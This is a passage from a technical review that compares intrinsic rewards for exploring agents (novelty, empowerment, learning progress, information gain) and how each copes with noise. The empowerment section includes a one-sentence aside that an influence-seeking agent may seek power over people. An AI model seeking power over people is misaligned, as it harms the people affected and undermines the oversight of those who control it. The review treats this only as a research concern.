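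Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, and their results favor novelty over learning. They recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57. Each person moved through a network of 61 pictures by clicking on one of three disks below each picture, and had to reach a goal picture five times. One disk on the way to the goals led to a region of 50 pictures that contained no goals. There, two of the three disks led to another of the 50 at random, like a remote control changing the channel on a television, and the third led back out.

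There were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each person could reach only one. Those who found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking for a better one, and they spent the most time in the random region. Their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds, although they could have worked out that the region led nowhere. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal kept going back to the region too, even though no better prize existed. Poor memory of the route does not obviously explain this. When asked afterwards to draw the connections between the pictures, 30 of the 57 people correctly reconstructed the entire path from the trap pictures, which sent people back to the start, to the last picture before the goal.

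Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted models with different intrinsic rewards to these choices. A reward for novelty, meaning pictures the person had rarely seen, explained them best, and information gain came second, ahead of surprisal. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) had already found that novelty drives exploration before people find their first reward, but that experiment had no random region.

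These results only partly conflict with those of Ten and colleagues, because the two groups tested different formulas. Modirshanechi and colleagues did not fit a learning progress model, but they expect their conclusion to apply to learning progress, which they class with information gain because both fade with experience. Ten and colleagues found that progress still mattered after they added a term for familiarity, but they did not treat novelty as a serious alternative explanation, because in their task it depended only on a person's past choices. The tasks also differed. In the monster task, people were told after every guess whether they were right, which makes progress easy to notice. The picture network gave no such feedback, and its random region offered 50 different pictures and, for most people, some hope of a larger prize.

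## Does empowerment reward facts about the world?

Empowerment depends on what the agent's actions can do, whereas prediction error, information gain and learning progress depend on what the agent does not yet know. Mavor-Parker and colleagues list controllability among the proposed solutions to the noisy TV problem. It works well when the agent knows how the world responds to its actions, but in practice the agent has to estimate this and can overestimate its control.

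### A message from the agent to itself

*Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats the agent as the sender of a message and its own sensors as the receiver. The agent performs a sequence of n actions and then takes a sensor reading. Its empowerment is the capacity of the channel from those actions to that reading. An agent with three bits of empowerment has as much influence as one that can choose freely among eight readings.

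The definition of empowerment leaves out any influence the agent can't perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. This ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* calculates empowerment for an agent in a grid world. The agent senses its own position, and at each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A nearby box that it can push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. If its sensors do not register the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere.

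*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves a general version of this for worlds without randomness. An agent's influence over its observations cannot exceed its influence over the world, and is lower if its sensors give the same reading for outcomes it could otherwise have told apart. An agent therefore can't raise its true empowerment by blinding itself.

### Why noise cancels out

In symbols, Kiefer's reading of the formula as variety minus lack of control is:

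I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Suppose the lamp with the two-way switch shares a room with a television that shows one of eight pictures at random, whatever the agent does. If the agent presses each button half the time, the lamp contributes one bit of variety and the television three, so the first term is four bits. The action determines the lamp's state but doesn't help predict the picture, so the second term is three bits. The difference is one bit, the same as without the television. Noise that is independent of the agent's actions adds equally to both terms.

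### The television with a remote control

Now suppose the agent stands in front of the television with a two-button remote control. "Hold" keeps the current picture. "Refresh" draws one of the eight pictures at random, possibly the same one again, which produces the action-triggered noise that ICM fails to handle.

If the agent presses each button half the time, the current picture stays on the screen with probability 9/16, and each of the other seven appears with probability 1/16. The uncertainty about the next picture is then 2.22 bits. Once the button is known, the uncertainty is zero bits for "hold" and three bits for "refresh", an average of 1.5 bits. The difference is about 0.72 bits.

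Empowerment is the maximum over all choices of how often to press each of the two buttons, and pressing them equally often may not give that maximum. Klyubin and colleagues find it with a method usually called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

1. Start with any mix of actions, such as equal probabilities.
2. Average the forecasts for all the actions, weighted by the mix.
3. For each action, measure the KL divergence of its own forecast from this average. A large divergence means that the result makes the action easy to recognize.
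4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat until every action still in use has the same divergence. That value is the capacity.

For the remote control, the first round gives a divergence of 0.83 bits for "hold" and 0.60 for "refresh", so the probability of "refresh" falls from 50% to 46%. The probability settles at 45%, where both divergences are 0.72 bits. The capacity is less than one bit because "refresh" sometimes draws the same picture again, which looks like "hold".

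With more pictures this happens less often, so the capacity rises, but it can never exceed one bit because there are only two buttons. The table compares the capacity with the surprisal an agent receives for each refresh, both in bits.

| Number of pictures | Surprisal per refresh | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.99 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error presses "refresh" forever, and each doubling of the number of pictures adds another bit to its reward. An agent rewarded for empowerment prefers the lamp, whose switch always does what the agent chose. If the agent can't control anything else, it may still stay by the television, but its reward comes from the choice between the two buttons, not from the random pictures. A remote control that could select any of the eight pictures would give it three bits of empowerment.

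### When the agent is wrong about its control

These calculations use the true probabilities. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the result objective empowerment. If the agent uses its own beliefs instead, the result is subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has.

Ignorance usually makes the subjective figure too low. In the earlier lamp example, the switch's true value is one bit, but an agent that gives equal odds to normal and reversed wiring calculates zero. An agent that is 90% sure of the wiring calculates 0.53 bits, and one that is certain calculates one bit. An agent that is certain of the wrong wiring also gets the correct figure, even though it mispredicts the lamp on every press, because the formula measures whether the buttons have different effects and not which button does what.

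False confidence can also make the figure too high. Suppose a screen turns black or white at random, whatever the agent presses. The agent's true empowerment is zero, but an agent that is 90% sure its presses control the color calculates 0.53 bits, and one that is completely sure calculates 1 bit. If the reward comes entirely from the agent's own model, the agent gets more total reward by keeping this false belief than by correcting it, so subjective empowerment fails the third check.

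Errors in the model can also change which states attract the agent. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, describes an agent that has to learn its own model of how the world changes. Empowerment should lead it to states where its actions determine what happens next, but Kobayashi warns that modelling errors may instead make it favor states where its intervention increases uncertainty.

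An accurate agent can sometimes gain by learning. Wilson and colleagues show this using a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it sees the same thing forever.

- At the start, left and right both offer even odds of cheese or shock, so they count as one option and the cue as another. Empowerment is one bit.
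- In either arm, every action has the same result, and empowerment is zero.
- After the cue, the agent knows what each of its three actions will show it, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

However, the gain depends on what counts as an observation. In the standard version of this task, the agent also observes its own position, so all three actions have visibly different results from the start. Empowerment is therefore already at its maximum, and the cue can't raise it. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about, such as cheese and shock.

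### Learning to guess the action

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs a forecast for every sequence of actions. The grid world's five actions give 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) replaced this enumeration with an estimate that neural networks can learn from images.

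Belikov derives a simple one-step version. A network looks at the observations before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took, much as ICM's inverse model does. The reward is

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

where π is the probability with which the agent chose the action and q is the probability the network gives to that action after seeing the result. The reward is positive when the result makes the action easier to identify. Belikov shows that its average can't exceed the agent's true influence, and equals that influence only if the network's guesses have the right probabilities.

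This protects against false confidence as long as the network has to predict real actions. The table shows the average reward in bits when the agent presses each button half the time. The network's confidence is the probability it assigns to the button that would produce the result if the device worked normally.

| Confidence | Calculated from the agent's own model | Real presses of a normal switch | Real presses with the random screen |
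|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.58 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.85 | −0.74 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.99 | −2.33 |

Confidence earns reward in the second column whether or not it is justified, but in the last two columns only for the switch that works. The reward also has to be computed on presses the network has not yet trained on. Otherwise the network could memorize which button went with which result and earn a positive reward for the random screen, as can happen when learning progress is measured on the same flip the network trained on.

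Mohamed and Rezende tested their method in small simulated worlds, where agents learned, for example, to block flowing lava and to avoid a predator. One NeurIPS reviewer was unimpressed and summed up the experiments as "we tried it on some toy problems and it seemed to work ok".

### Having options and using them

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the most influence an agent could have from where it is, and effective empowerment is the influence a particular policy actually exerts. The paper illustrates the difference by comparing a hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there, with every trail still available, to one who sets off down one of the trails. Klyubin and colleagues defined the potential kind. Methods that teach an agent a set of distinct skills, such as "go left" and "go right",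 usually maximize the effective kind.

In one grid world, the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway with a key at the top, and it needs the key to enter some areas. The policy that seeks potential empowerment fetches the key, which is valuable only because of what the agent can do with it, and then goes to the center of the room, where the agent has the most distinguishable skills.

Ji and colleagues also prove a general version of the remote control result, in which the forecasts for "hold" and "refresh" were equally far from the average. Potential empowerment is the radius, measured in KL divergence, of the set of futures the agent can reach, and the best skills all lie at that distance from the center. Potential empowerment is therefore a fact about the world and the agent's abilities, provided the set of reachable futures is the true one.

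The fact that empowerment rewards is not always useful. In a world with finitely many states, potential empowerment guarantees a minimum level of success on a new task, if the task is equally likely to favor any state. But a place with two reliable outcomes can have more empowerment than a place with three less reliable ones, even though the second prepares the agent better for an unknown task. The mismatch can be extreme in continuous worlds. An agent that can set a pen down in any of 1,000 distinguishable positions, a hair's breadth apart, has almost ten bits of empowerment, even if the choice affects nothing else.

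Another drawback of effective empowerment is that rewarding an agent for exerting influence may discourage it from simply following the evidence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions, and proves that plasticity and empowerment can conflict. For example, if an agent's observations dictate every action, its actions add no information of their own, so it exerts no influence by the paper's measure.

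### Estimating control from recorded data

An agent that learns by acting can discover that its actions don't control a screen, but one that learns only from recordings can't test this. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment in this harder setting. Its program learns where each of 50 skills would probably lead, and adjusts the skills so that their destinations become easier to tell apart.

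They also add a little random noise to the actions, so that skills count as different only if their results are clearly separate. Without the noise, in a continuous, deterministic world, the formula would give nearly its maximum value for any skills whose paths never shared a state, however close together those paths ran.

The estimates matched what the researchers expected. In a maze, empowerment was highest at junctions and low in dead ends. In a simulated soccer arena, it was high next to the ball and dropped when the agent kicked the ball away. In a maze with teleporters that sent the agent to a random exit, empowerment collapsed at the entrances, as the formula predicts for random outcomes the agent can trigger but not control.

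Garg and colleagues could check these maps only by eye, because no one can calculate the true values in worlds like these. They also adapted four existing estimators to recorded data, and none produced a comparable map. One reported nearly the maximum possible control almost everywhere, and another gave values with almost no upper limit. The researchers explain that new data normally corrects such errors, but recordings provide none. An agent rewarded by either estimator would get credit for control it might not have.

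They then used their own estimate of empowerment as a bonus for agents learning to reach goals. The bonus sped up learning and improved success rates in five combinations of task and dataset, compared with the same agents without it, and made little difference in the rest. It depended on the highest empowerment the agent reached at any point on its path, because adding empowerment to the reward at each step might lead the agent to stay in a place with many options. They reduced the bonus to zero by halfway through training.

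### Control the agent already has

That precaution reflects a common objection that empowerment rewards an agent for the control it already has rather than for learning anything new. In the world of four boxes, the agent stays at the switch and may never look at the sealed coin. Belikov makes a similar point about an agent that stays in a small area with many reachable states. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found this behavior in a grid with two unreliable food sources. Their empowerment agent mostly stayed near one source, while an agent rewarded for varied actions kept moving between the two.

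Klyubin and colleagues' own example of evolution goes further. If sensors are costly and empowerment determines which animals survive, animals that live in total darkness will lose their eyes. If they can produce a flash of light, they will keep both the flash and the eyes, even if the flash serves no other purpose. By the same reasoning, an agent has no incentive to pay for a sensor that reports only things it can't influence and that don't affect what it can do. (An agent that seeks influence may also seek power over people, which is a separate worry.)

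Knowledge is often necessary for control, as in the T-shaped maze. If the side of the sealed coin were the combination to a safe, an empowerment agent would have a reason to look. But the agent first has to expect that learning will help. An agent that goes wherever its current estimate of empowerment is highest will walk past a switch with unknown wiring, even if that switch is the one device it could learn to control, because it doesn't yet know that the switch is useful. An agent rewarded for information gain would approach the switch because the wiring is unknown.

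Klyubin and colleagues allow the agent to count a series of readings instead of only the last one, which can solve this problem. Suppose the agent presses twice and looks at the lamp after each press. Even without knowing the wiring, it can tell whether it pressed the same button twice, because then the second press doesn't change the lamp. Its empowerment over the pair of readings is one bit instead of zero, which is enough to make the switch worth visiting, though an agent that knew the wiring would have two bits.

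People seem to combine the two motives. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analyzed data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. The paper calls an object empowering if players can use it to make many others, which is a looser meaning than channel capacity. Players tried to make combinations that would succeed, but they also favored objects that would open up more possibilities.

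This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognizable objects. Players apparently used what they already knew about the world to estimate what an object could do, so they couldn't make that estimate when they didn't recognize the objects, just as the agent can't when it doesn't know the wiring. We can't tell from the game whether people value control apart from discovery, because every new object provides both.

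No published experiment appears to compare empowerment with all three other families in front of a stochastic distractor. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares novelty, information gain and empowerment, but leaves out learning progress. It also tests combinations of information gain and empowerment, on the grounds that information gain improves the model an agent needs to calculate its empowerment. Garg and colleagues compared their bonus with RND, including in the maze with random teleporters. However, their agents also had goals to reach, and none received a reward for information gain or learning progress.

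## Which formulas held up when tested side by side?

Four studies have compared several of these formulas in noisy worlds, and their results seem to conflict. Ensembles resist noise in one study but lose a third of their coverage in another, and one form of learning progress does worse than moving at random. Much of the disagreement comes from details such as which observation the agent tests itself on and how well its predictors learn.

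### Fourteen rewards and two kinds of learner

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, used the simplest world. At each step, the agent looks at one of several hidden numbers. Each number has its own predictor, which updates only when the agent looks at that number. The aim is to keep the predictors' average error low, but the agent can't observe that average, so it chooses where to look using only its intrinsic reward.

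The first problem has four numbers. One is constant, and two are noise, taking a new random value each time the agent looks. The last drifts a small random distance at each step, so there is always more to learn about it. An ideal agent samples everything at first, loses interest in the constant and then in the noise, and ends up looking mostly at the drifting number.

Each predictor moves its estimate w part of the way toward the latest reading c:

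w ← w + α · (c − w)

The step size α controls how far a predictor's estimate moves with each update. Some predictors kept α fixed, while others used Autostep, which lowers α when the errors keep changing sign, as they do for noise, and keeps it high when the sign stays the same. Linke and colleagues call a learner introspective if it adjusts its own rate of learning like this.

They collected 14 intrinsic rewards and left four that performed poorly out of the results. The best of the rest was Weight Change, the distance that the estimate moves:

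r = α · |c − w|

With a fixed α, this is prediction error multiplied by a constant, so the agent keeps earning reward from noise. An adjustable α gives a different result. The table shows the average reward per look for an agent that keeps looking at the same number, using the study's noise and drift levels.

| Step size | Noisy number | Drifting number |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 for both | 0.082 | 0.058 |
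| 0.01 for noise, 0.5 for drift | 0.008 | 0.146 |

In the experiments, Weight Change drew the agent to the noise when step sizes were fixed, but with Autostep it produced almost ideal behavior and the lowest error of any reward, 0.108, compared with 0.292 for squared prediction error. A reward based on the average signed error, in which noise cancels out, did nearly as well at 0.109.

The quality of the learner mattered more than which of the better rewards it used. Autostep roughly halved the errors in all cases. An agent that looked at all four numbers almost equally often still reached an error of 0.124.

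That agent's reward was a version of learning progress, adapted from Oudeyer and colleagues, that measures how much the average error has changed between two periods. Only one of the tested combinations of period lengths led to good behavior with fixed step sizes, and none did with Autostep. A predictor that follows the drifting number closely has a steady error, so the formula measures no progress even though the predictor never stops learning.

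In a second problem, where the numbers swapped roles after 50,000 steps, slowing the predictors down made the agent's choices look better but increased its error. With a fixed step size of about 0.008, the progress reward led to choices fairly close to the ideal, but the error was 0.650. With a step size of 0.25, the agent chose uniformly and the error was 0.300. The reward favored the drifting numbers only when their predictors lagged well behind, so sensible-looking exploration was a poor guide to how much the agent knew.

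The last problem had eight numbers, including one that stayed constant except for jumps of about ten, which occurred once every 200 steps on average. Weight Change learned fastest and finished with the lowest error. An approximate version of information gain made the agent choose the jumping number almost every time, and it did worse than uniform choice. Linke and colleagues attributed this to their approximation, which assumed the wrong kind of distribution and relied on learners that don't track uncertainty.

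In theory, Weight Change and information gain are close relatives. If a learner's belief is a bell curve of fixed variance σ², the KL divergence between its beliefs before and after an update is

(change in estimate)² / 2σ²

Weight Change is therefore a substitute for information gain that takes little computation, provided that the learner changes its estimate only when the data justify it. For a learner with a fixed step size, the researchers write, the change reflects "only the inadequacy of the learner". They conclude that designers should build better learners and keep the rewards simple. A system that can detect when a predictor is fitting noise can correct the predictor instead of adding a correction to the reward.

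This is the most thorough of the four studies, with more than 50,000 combinations of settings and 200 runs of each. But most of the results show each reward at its best settings, which a designer facing a new problem would not know. Weight Change has no settings of its own, and its behavior changed little across the Autostep settings tested.

### Subtracting the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang keep the learner unchanged and change what the reward subtracts. Ideally, they would reward each update of the world model for how much it reduces the error on everything the agent has seen so far, but this would require rerunning the model on the agent's whole history at every step.

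Adding up the rewards over the whole of training gives a shortcut. Suppose the model's error on one picture falls from 8 to 5 and later to 2. The two improvements add up to 6, which is the first error minus the last. If the agent does not discount later rewards, each visit therefore contributes its error at the time minus the error that will remain at the end of training. No one knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

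r = current error − estimated final error

The critic learns from the error remaining right after each world model update. It only has to learn how hard a place is to predict, not what will appear there, so it can learn faster than the world model. In the experiment, its estimate for noisy places came within 5% of the true value after 400 of 35,000 steps.

Two older rewards fit the same formula. The reward is raw prediction error if the estimate is always zero, and one-step learning progress if the estimate is the error on the same observation after one update. Bhaskara and Wang could therefore use the same kind of world model for every agent and vary only the reward.

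The agents moved around a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in the left half always showed the same picture, while cells in the right half showed a new random picture at every visit. Each agent started in the right half. The table gives the average error of the agent's model on the left half after 35,000 steps, and the share of time the agent spent there late in training. Each figure is an average over five runs.

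| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| RND, given the picture | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| RND, given the cell's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Critic with a separate entry for each cell | 1.91 | 32% |
| Critic with a neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
| True noise level instead of an estimate | 1.74 | 95% |

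An untrained model would score about 7, so the agent with raw prediction error learned essentially nothing about the left half. RND did almost as badly when it received the pictures, because every random picture was new to it. When it received the cell's position instead, its reward faded with repeated visits, and it beat every other method without a critic. An agent with only a camera could not use the position alone, because its images would include the noise.

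One-step progress did worse than random moves largely because it tests the model on the picture it has just trained on, which rewards the agent for fitting noise. Bhaskara and Wang argue in their theory that the expected improvement on noise is zero, which is true for a new random picture but not for the one the model has just fitted. They also replaced negative rewards with zero, so losses could not cancel the false gains.

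Random movement was also unusually effective in this grid. There are no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half, so it will almost certainly wander in. Bhaskara and Wang say that random movement would do far worse in a maze, and that their result does not show that it is better than one-step progress in general.

The critic partly shares this problem, because it also learns from errors on pictures the model has just fitted. If it predicted those errors perfectly, its average reward would equal that of one-step progress, before negative values are replaced. Its advantage must therefore come from averaging over many visits and generalizing between cells, as Bhaskara and Wang suggest. The error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps with the neural critic, 25,300 with the critic that has separate entries, and 34,400 with one-step progress.

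The time each agent spent in each half does not explain the results very well. The critic with separate entries spent about as much time among the learnable pictures as one-step progress did, yet its final error was a third lower. Bhaskara and Wang blame the visit-count agent's failure on the time it spent with noise, but the random agent spent even more time there and had less than half the error. The results may also depend on the order of the visits or on how much the network forgets about one cell while it trains on others, but the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

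The grid's noise is also especially convenient because a single number describes it perfectly. The best prediction for a random pixel is halfway between black and white, and every random picture is exactly 7.07 away from that prediction.

Other noise would keep earning the agent reward if negative rewards still counted as zero. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the model predicts 0.9. Its error is 0.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails, which averages 0.18. Subtracting this average gives rewards of −0.08 for heads and +0.72 for tails, which cancel out over time. If the program sets the negative rewards to zero, the agent earns an average of 0.072 per flip forever.

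A crude world model causes the same problem here as it did for AMA. The critic subtracts both the noise and the mistakes that the model can't correct, so the agent may ignore patterns that a better model could learn. Bhaskara and Wang regard this as an efficient use of a limited model.

### Predicting the previous model's error

The Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) of Hou and colleagues also uses a second network to predict errors, but it looks backward instead of forward.

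1. The agent sees a new image and calculates the logarithm of the world model's average squared error.
2. An error model predicts what this figure would typically have been for the previous version of the world model.
3. The reward is the predicted old figure minus the current one.
4. After a fixed number of steps, both networks train on the new data, and the cycle starts again.

The program calculates the reward before the world model trains on the new image, which avoids the flaw in one-step progress. γ-Progress has to keep an old copy of the world model, but the error model makes that unnecessary. For noise, the old and new errors are the same on average, so the expected reward is zero.

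The logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportional improvement in squared error. A fall from 1 to 0.1 earns about 2.3, and so does a fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. This helps when errors differ greatly in size, but an agent could also earn a lot by perfecting forecasts that were already good enough.

Hou and colleagues describe their reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their theorem doesn't prove that the reward rises with information gain. It proves only that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant and that, under certain conditions, one is zero exactly when the other is. If the constant is 1, the theorem allows a reward of 3 for an experience with an information gain of 1 and a reward of 2 for an experience with an information gain of 2. The agent would then prefer the less informative experience.

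The theorem also concerns a slightly different reward, based on the new model's error on the data it has just fitted. The program uses the model's error on an image it hasn't trained on, so only the program's reward can be negative. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that information gain lies between these two measures of improvement, so a lower bound for one need not hold for the other.

A second theorem is meant to show that the agent needs the error model's average and can't just compare itself with one earlier model. The proof relies on a case where the earlier model fits the new data better than the new model does. But Hou and colleagues define the new model as the one that fits those data best, so this case can't occur. Averaging may still make the reward steadier in practice.

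### How LPM performed

The first experiment used handwritten digits. A picture of a zero always led to the same zero, and a picture of a one led to a random digit from two to nine. LPM's reward fell to zero in both cases after about 150 training steps. AMA's reward took about 400 steps, and until then it differed between the predictable and random cases. No agent chose what to look at, so the experiment tests only how quickly the rewards fade.

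Hou and colleagues tested agents that explored a 3D maze on intrinsic reward alone. The maze had three rooms and 2,176 possible states. They compared a version of the maze without noise, one with a flickering wall, and one in which choosing to stand still replaced the view with a random photograph. Agents using LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs.

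Hou and colleagues write that LPM also led without noise, but in the caption to their figure they rank EDT first there. EDT, which rewards observations unlike those the agent remembers, visited 1,276 states, only about seven more than the roughly 1,269 implied by LPM's stated average over the three mazes. LPM also apparently explored more with noise than without. Noise should not help, so differences of around 100 states may be partly chance, and LPM's average lead over the next best method was only 95.

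A test with a simulated car in a valley gives the clearest comparison. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows average coverage over five runs. EME is another method that rewards differences between observations.

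| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity (as in ICM) | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

When noise was added, inverse-dynamics curiosity fell from nearly the best result to the worst. Its filter is weak against noise that the agent triggers, which is the kind this world had. LPM's coverage fell the least, but without noise it covered 15 points less than the ensemble. With noise, LPM led the ensemble by six points, but its results varied by about 15 points from run to run, so five runs are too few to be confident about that lead.

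The losses also reflect more than attraction to noise, because even an agent that set the extra control at random would freeze the car about half the time and have fewer steps left for exploring. The table doesn't include a random agent, which would have shown how much coverage is lost this way.

In Atari games where agents were rewarded with both game score and intrinsic reward, LPM came first in four of six comparisons. Random photographs, which the agent could trigger by doing nothing, lowered LPM's score by less than 5% in Space Invaders and Up'n Down and made almost no difference in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in the ordinary version of Space Invaders but lost all of it when the photographs were available. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many. In a small maze with deadly lava, LPM did only about as well as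 ICM.

### Counting each disagreement once

*CIG* addresses a weakness of ensembles that is unrelated to noise. If the networks disagree about what lies beyond a junction, an agent planning 15 steps ahead can collect the disagreement reward each time its imagined path returns there, even though the first visit might resolve the disagreement. The paper's method, Conditional Information Gain, lowers the reward for repeat visits.

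The derivation starts with the information gain of a whole plan, which is the sum of what each step would reveal beyond the agent's existing data and the plan's earlier steps. No one can calculate this exactly for a large neural network, so the derivation simplifies it.

1. A small number of networks, M, stands in for all possible world models, and each counts as equally likely.
2. Every network's forecast is a bell curve, with the same noise variance σ² everywhere. Expected noise is then the same for every plan, so the most informative plan is the one with the highest overall uncertainty.
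3. A single bell curve with the same average and spread replaces the mixture of the M forecasts. This makes the overall uncertainty easy to calculate but can overstate it.

These steps mean the agent can learn only which of the M networks is right. That information is worth at most log M, as for any ensemble of M networks, and here the limit applies to the whole plan. Because the networks predict hundreds of values at once, one observation may be enough to identify the right network. The other 14 steps would then add no reward, however much of the world remained unknown.

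To get around this limit, the method compares the patterns of disagreement at each pair of steps and reduces each comparison to a single number. All 15 steps can then contribute. The price is that the total is no longer an upper or lower bound on information gain, so the final reward takes its shape from information gain without measuring it. The reward at step t is

r = log(disagreement at t + noise allowance − overlap with earlier steps)

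The noise allowance is σ² times the number of predicted values. Suppose the disagreement is 4 at each of two steps and the allowance is 1. The reward for the first step is log₂ 5, or 2.32. If the second step concerns something unrelated, its reward is the same. If it repeats the first, subtracting the overlap of 4²/5 = 3.2 leaves a disagreement of 0.8, and the reward falls to log₂ 1.8, or 0.85. With plain disagreement as the reward, both steps would get 4.

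The experiments covered twelve tasks, with five runs per method on each. All agents used the same type of world model, and none received task rewards. Six tasks took place in MiniGrid, where the agents had to find keys, open doors or move obstacles. In three of these, the "drop" action only gave the floor or a floating orb a random new color.

Without the distractor, CIG solved one task about ten times as often as Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble but counts repeats in full. In another task, APT, which rewards varied observations, succeeded about twice as often as CIG. With the distractor, APT, RND, ICM and E3B (which rewards novelty within an episode) almost stopped succeeding. Only CIG and Plan2Explore kept succeeding, with CIG ahead in all three tasks.

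A combination of E3B and Plan2Explore also failed there, even though it included ensemble disagreement. It multiplies the disagreement by E3B's novelty bonus, which still responds to new colors. Using an ensemble may not protect a formula from noise if another part of the formula rewards noise.

The other six tasks involved simulated robots. In a maze with a four-legged robot, one control could change the color of the walls. CIG kept nearly all its coverage, while Plan2Explore lost some. In a puzzle with nine buttons, pressing the middle one changed the robot's appearance. The combination that had failed in MiniGrid covered more of this puzzle with noise than without, and did better than any other method. *CIG* offers no clear explanation for this. CIG still had the highest average score over the twelve tasks, by a margin too large to attribute to variation between runs.

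In the robot maze, the agent stopped making progress early in training when the formula lacked the change that gets around the log M limit, and it learned more slowly without the overlap term. The noise allowance had no clear effect by itself.

### Is an ensemble immune to noise?

*CIG* describes ensemble methods as "immune to the distractor by construction". Its own results don't support this, since Plan2Explore, an ensemble method, lost coverage when the robot could recolor the walls. The ensemble in the car experiment also lost a third of its coverage, and the one Kim and colleagues tested usually fixated on noise.

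An ensemble's setup affects how quickly its networks' disagreement about noise fades. The five networks in *CIG* predict a compressed description of the scene, train on the same data and differ only in their starting weights.

Training ensemble members on the same data can make them agree much sooner. Members trained on separate flips of a fair coin disagree until their averages settle, but members trained on the same flips agree after the first one. The coin then stops attracting the agent, but the forecast is bad because every member predicts that same side every time. Neural networks with different starting weights won't agree this quickly, but they too can ignore noise because they share a mistake, rather than because they have learned that it is noise.

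Freezing adds to the loss in the car experiment, so the ensemble's failure explains only part of the 33%. The ensemble also kept more coverage than every method except LPM. On this evidence, disagreement resists noise much better than prediction error does, but its resistance is incomplete, and its early attraction to noise can do substantial harm.

### Why some measures of progress failed

One-step progress did worse than random movement in the grid, while LPM and γ-Progress did well in their own tests. The main difference is that LPM and γ-Progress test the model on new observations.

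New observations are not enough by themselves. The single-update comparison that Kim and colleagues tested also used them, and it was usually too weak to guide the agent. Linke and colleagues found another weakness with moving targets, where a learner that keeps up with the changes may show no drop in error.

### What the comparisons leave out

Three of the four studies introduce a new method, and in each the new method does best overall. In the fourth, Linke and colleagues mainly compare existing ideas, though they also argue for one of the rewards they tested. Inventors know how to set up their own methods, and a competing method may do badly because its settings don't suit the new world. AMA coped well with noise in its inventors' tests, where its performance depended heavily on one setting. In the car experiment, it had the lowest coverage even without noise, which may reflect a real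 weakness, poor settings, or both.

The studies also cover different families. In the table, ensemble disagreement counts as an approximation of information gain.

| World | Prediction error | Information gain | Learning progress | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden numbers | Yes | Approximate | Yes | No |
| Grid of pictures | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3D maze, car and Atari | Yes | Approximate (car only) | Yes | No |
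| MiniGrid and robots | Yes | Approximate | No | No |

No experiment has tested LPM, the neural critic and CIG side by side. Their scores can't be used to rank them because the tests measure different things, such as a model's accuracy or the number of places an agent visits.

None of the four studies includes empowerment. Linke and colleagues left it out because looking at a number in their world doesn't change its value, so empowerment would lead to uniform choice. Belikov compares it with the other families but reports no experiment.

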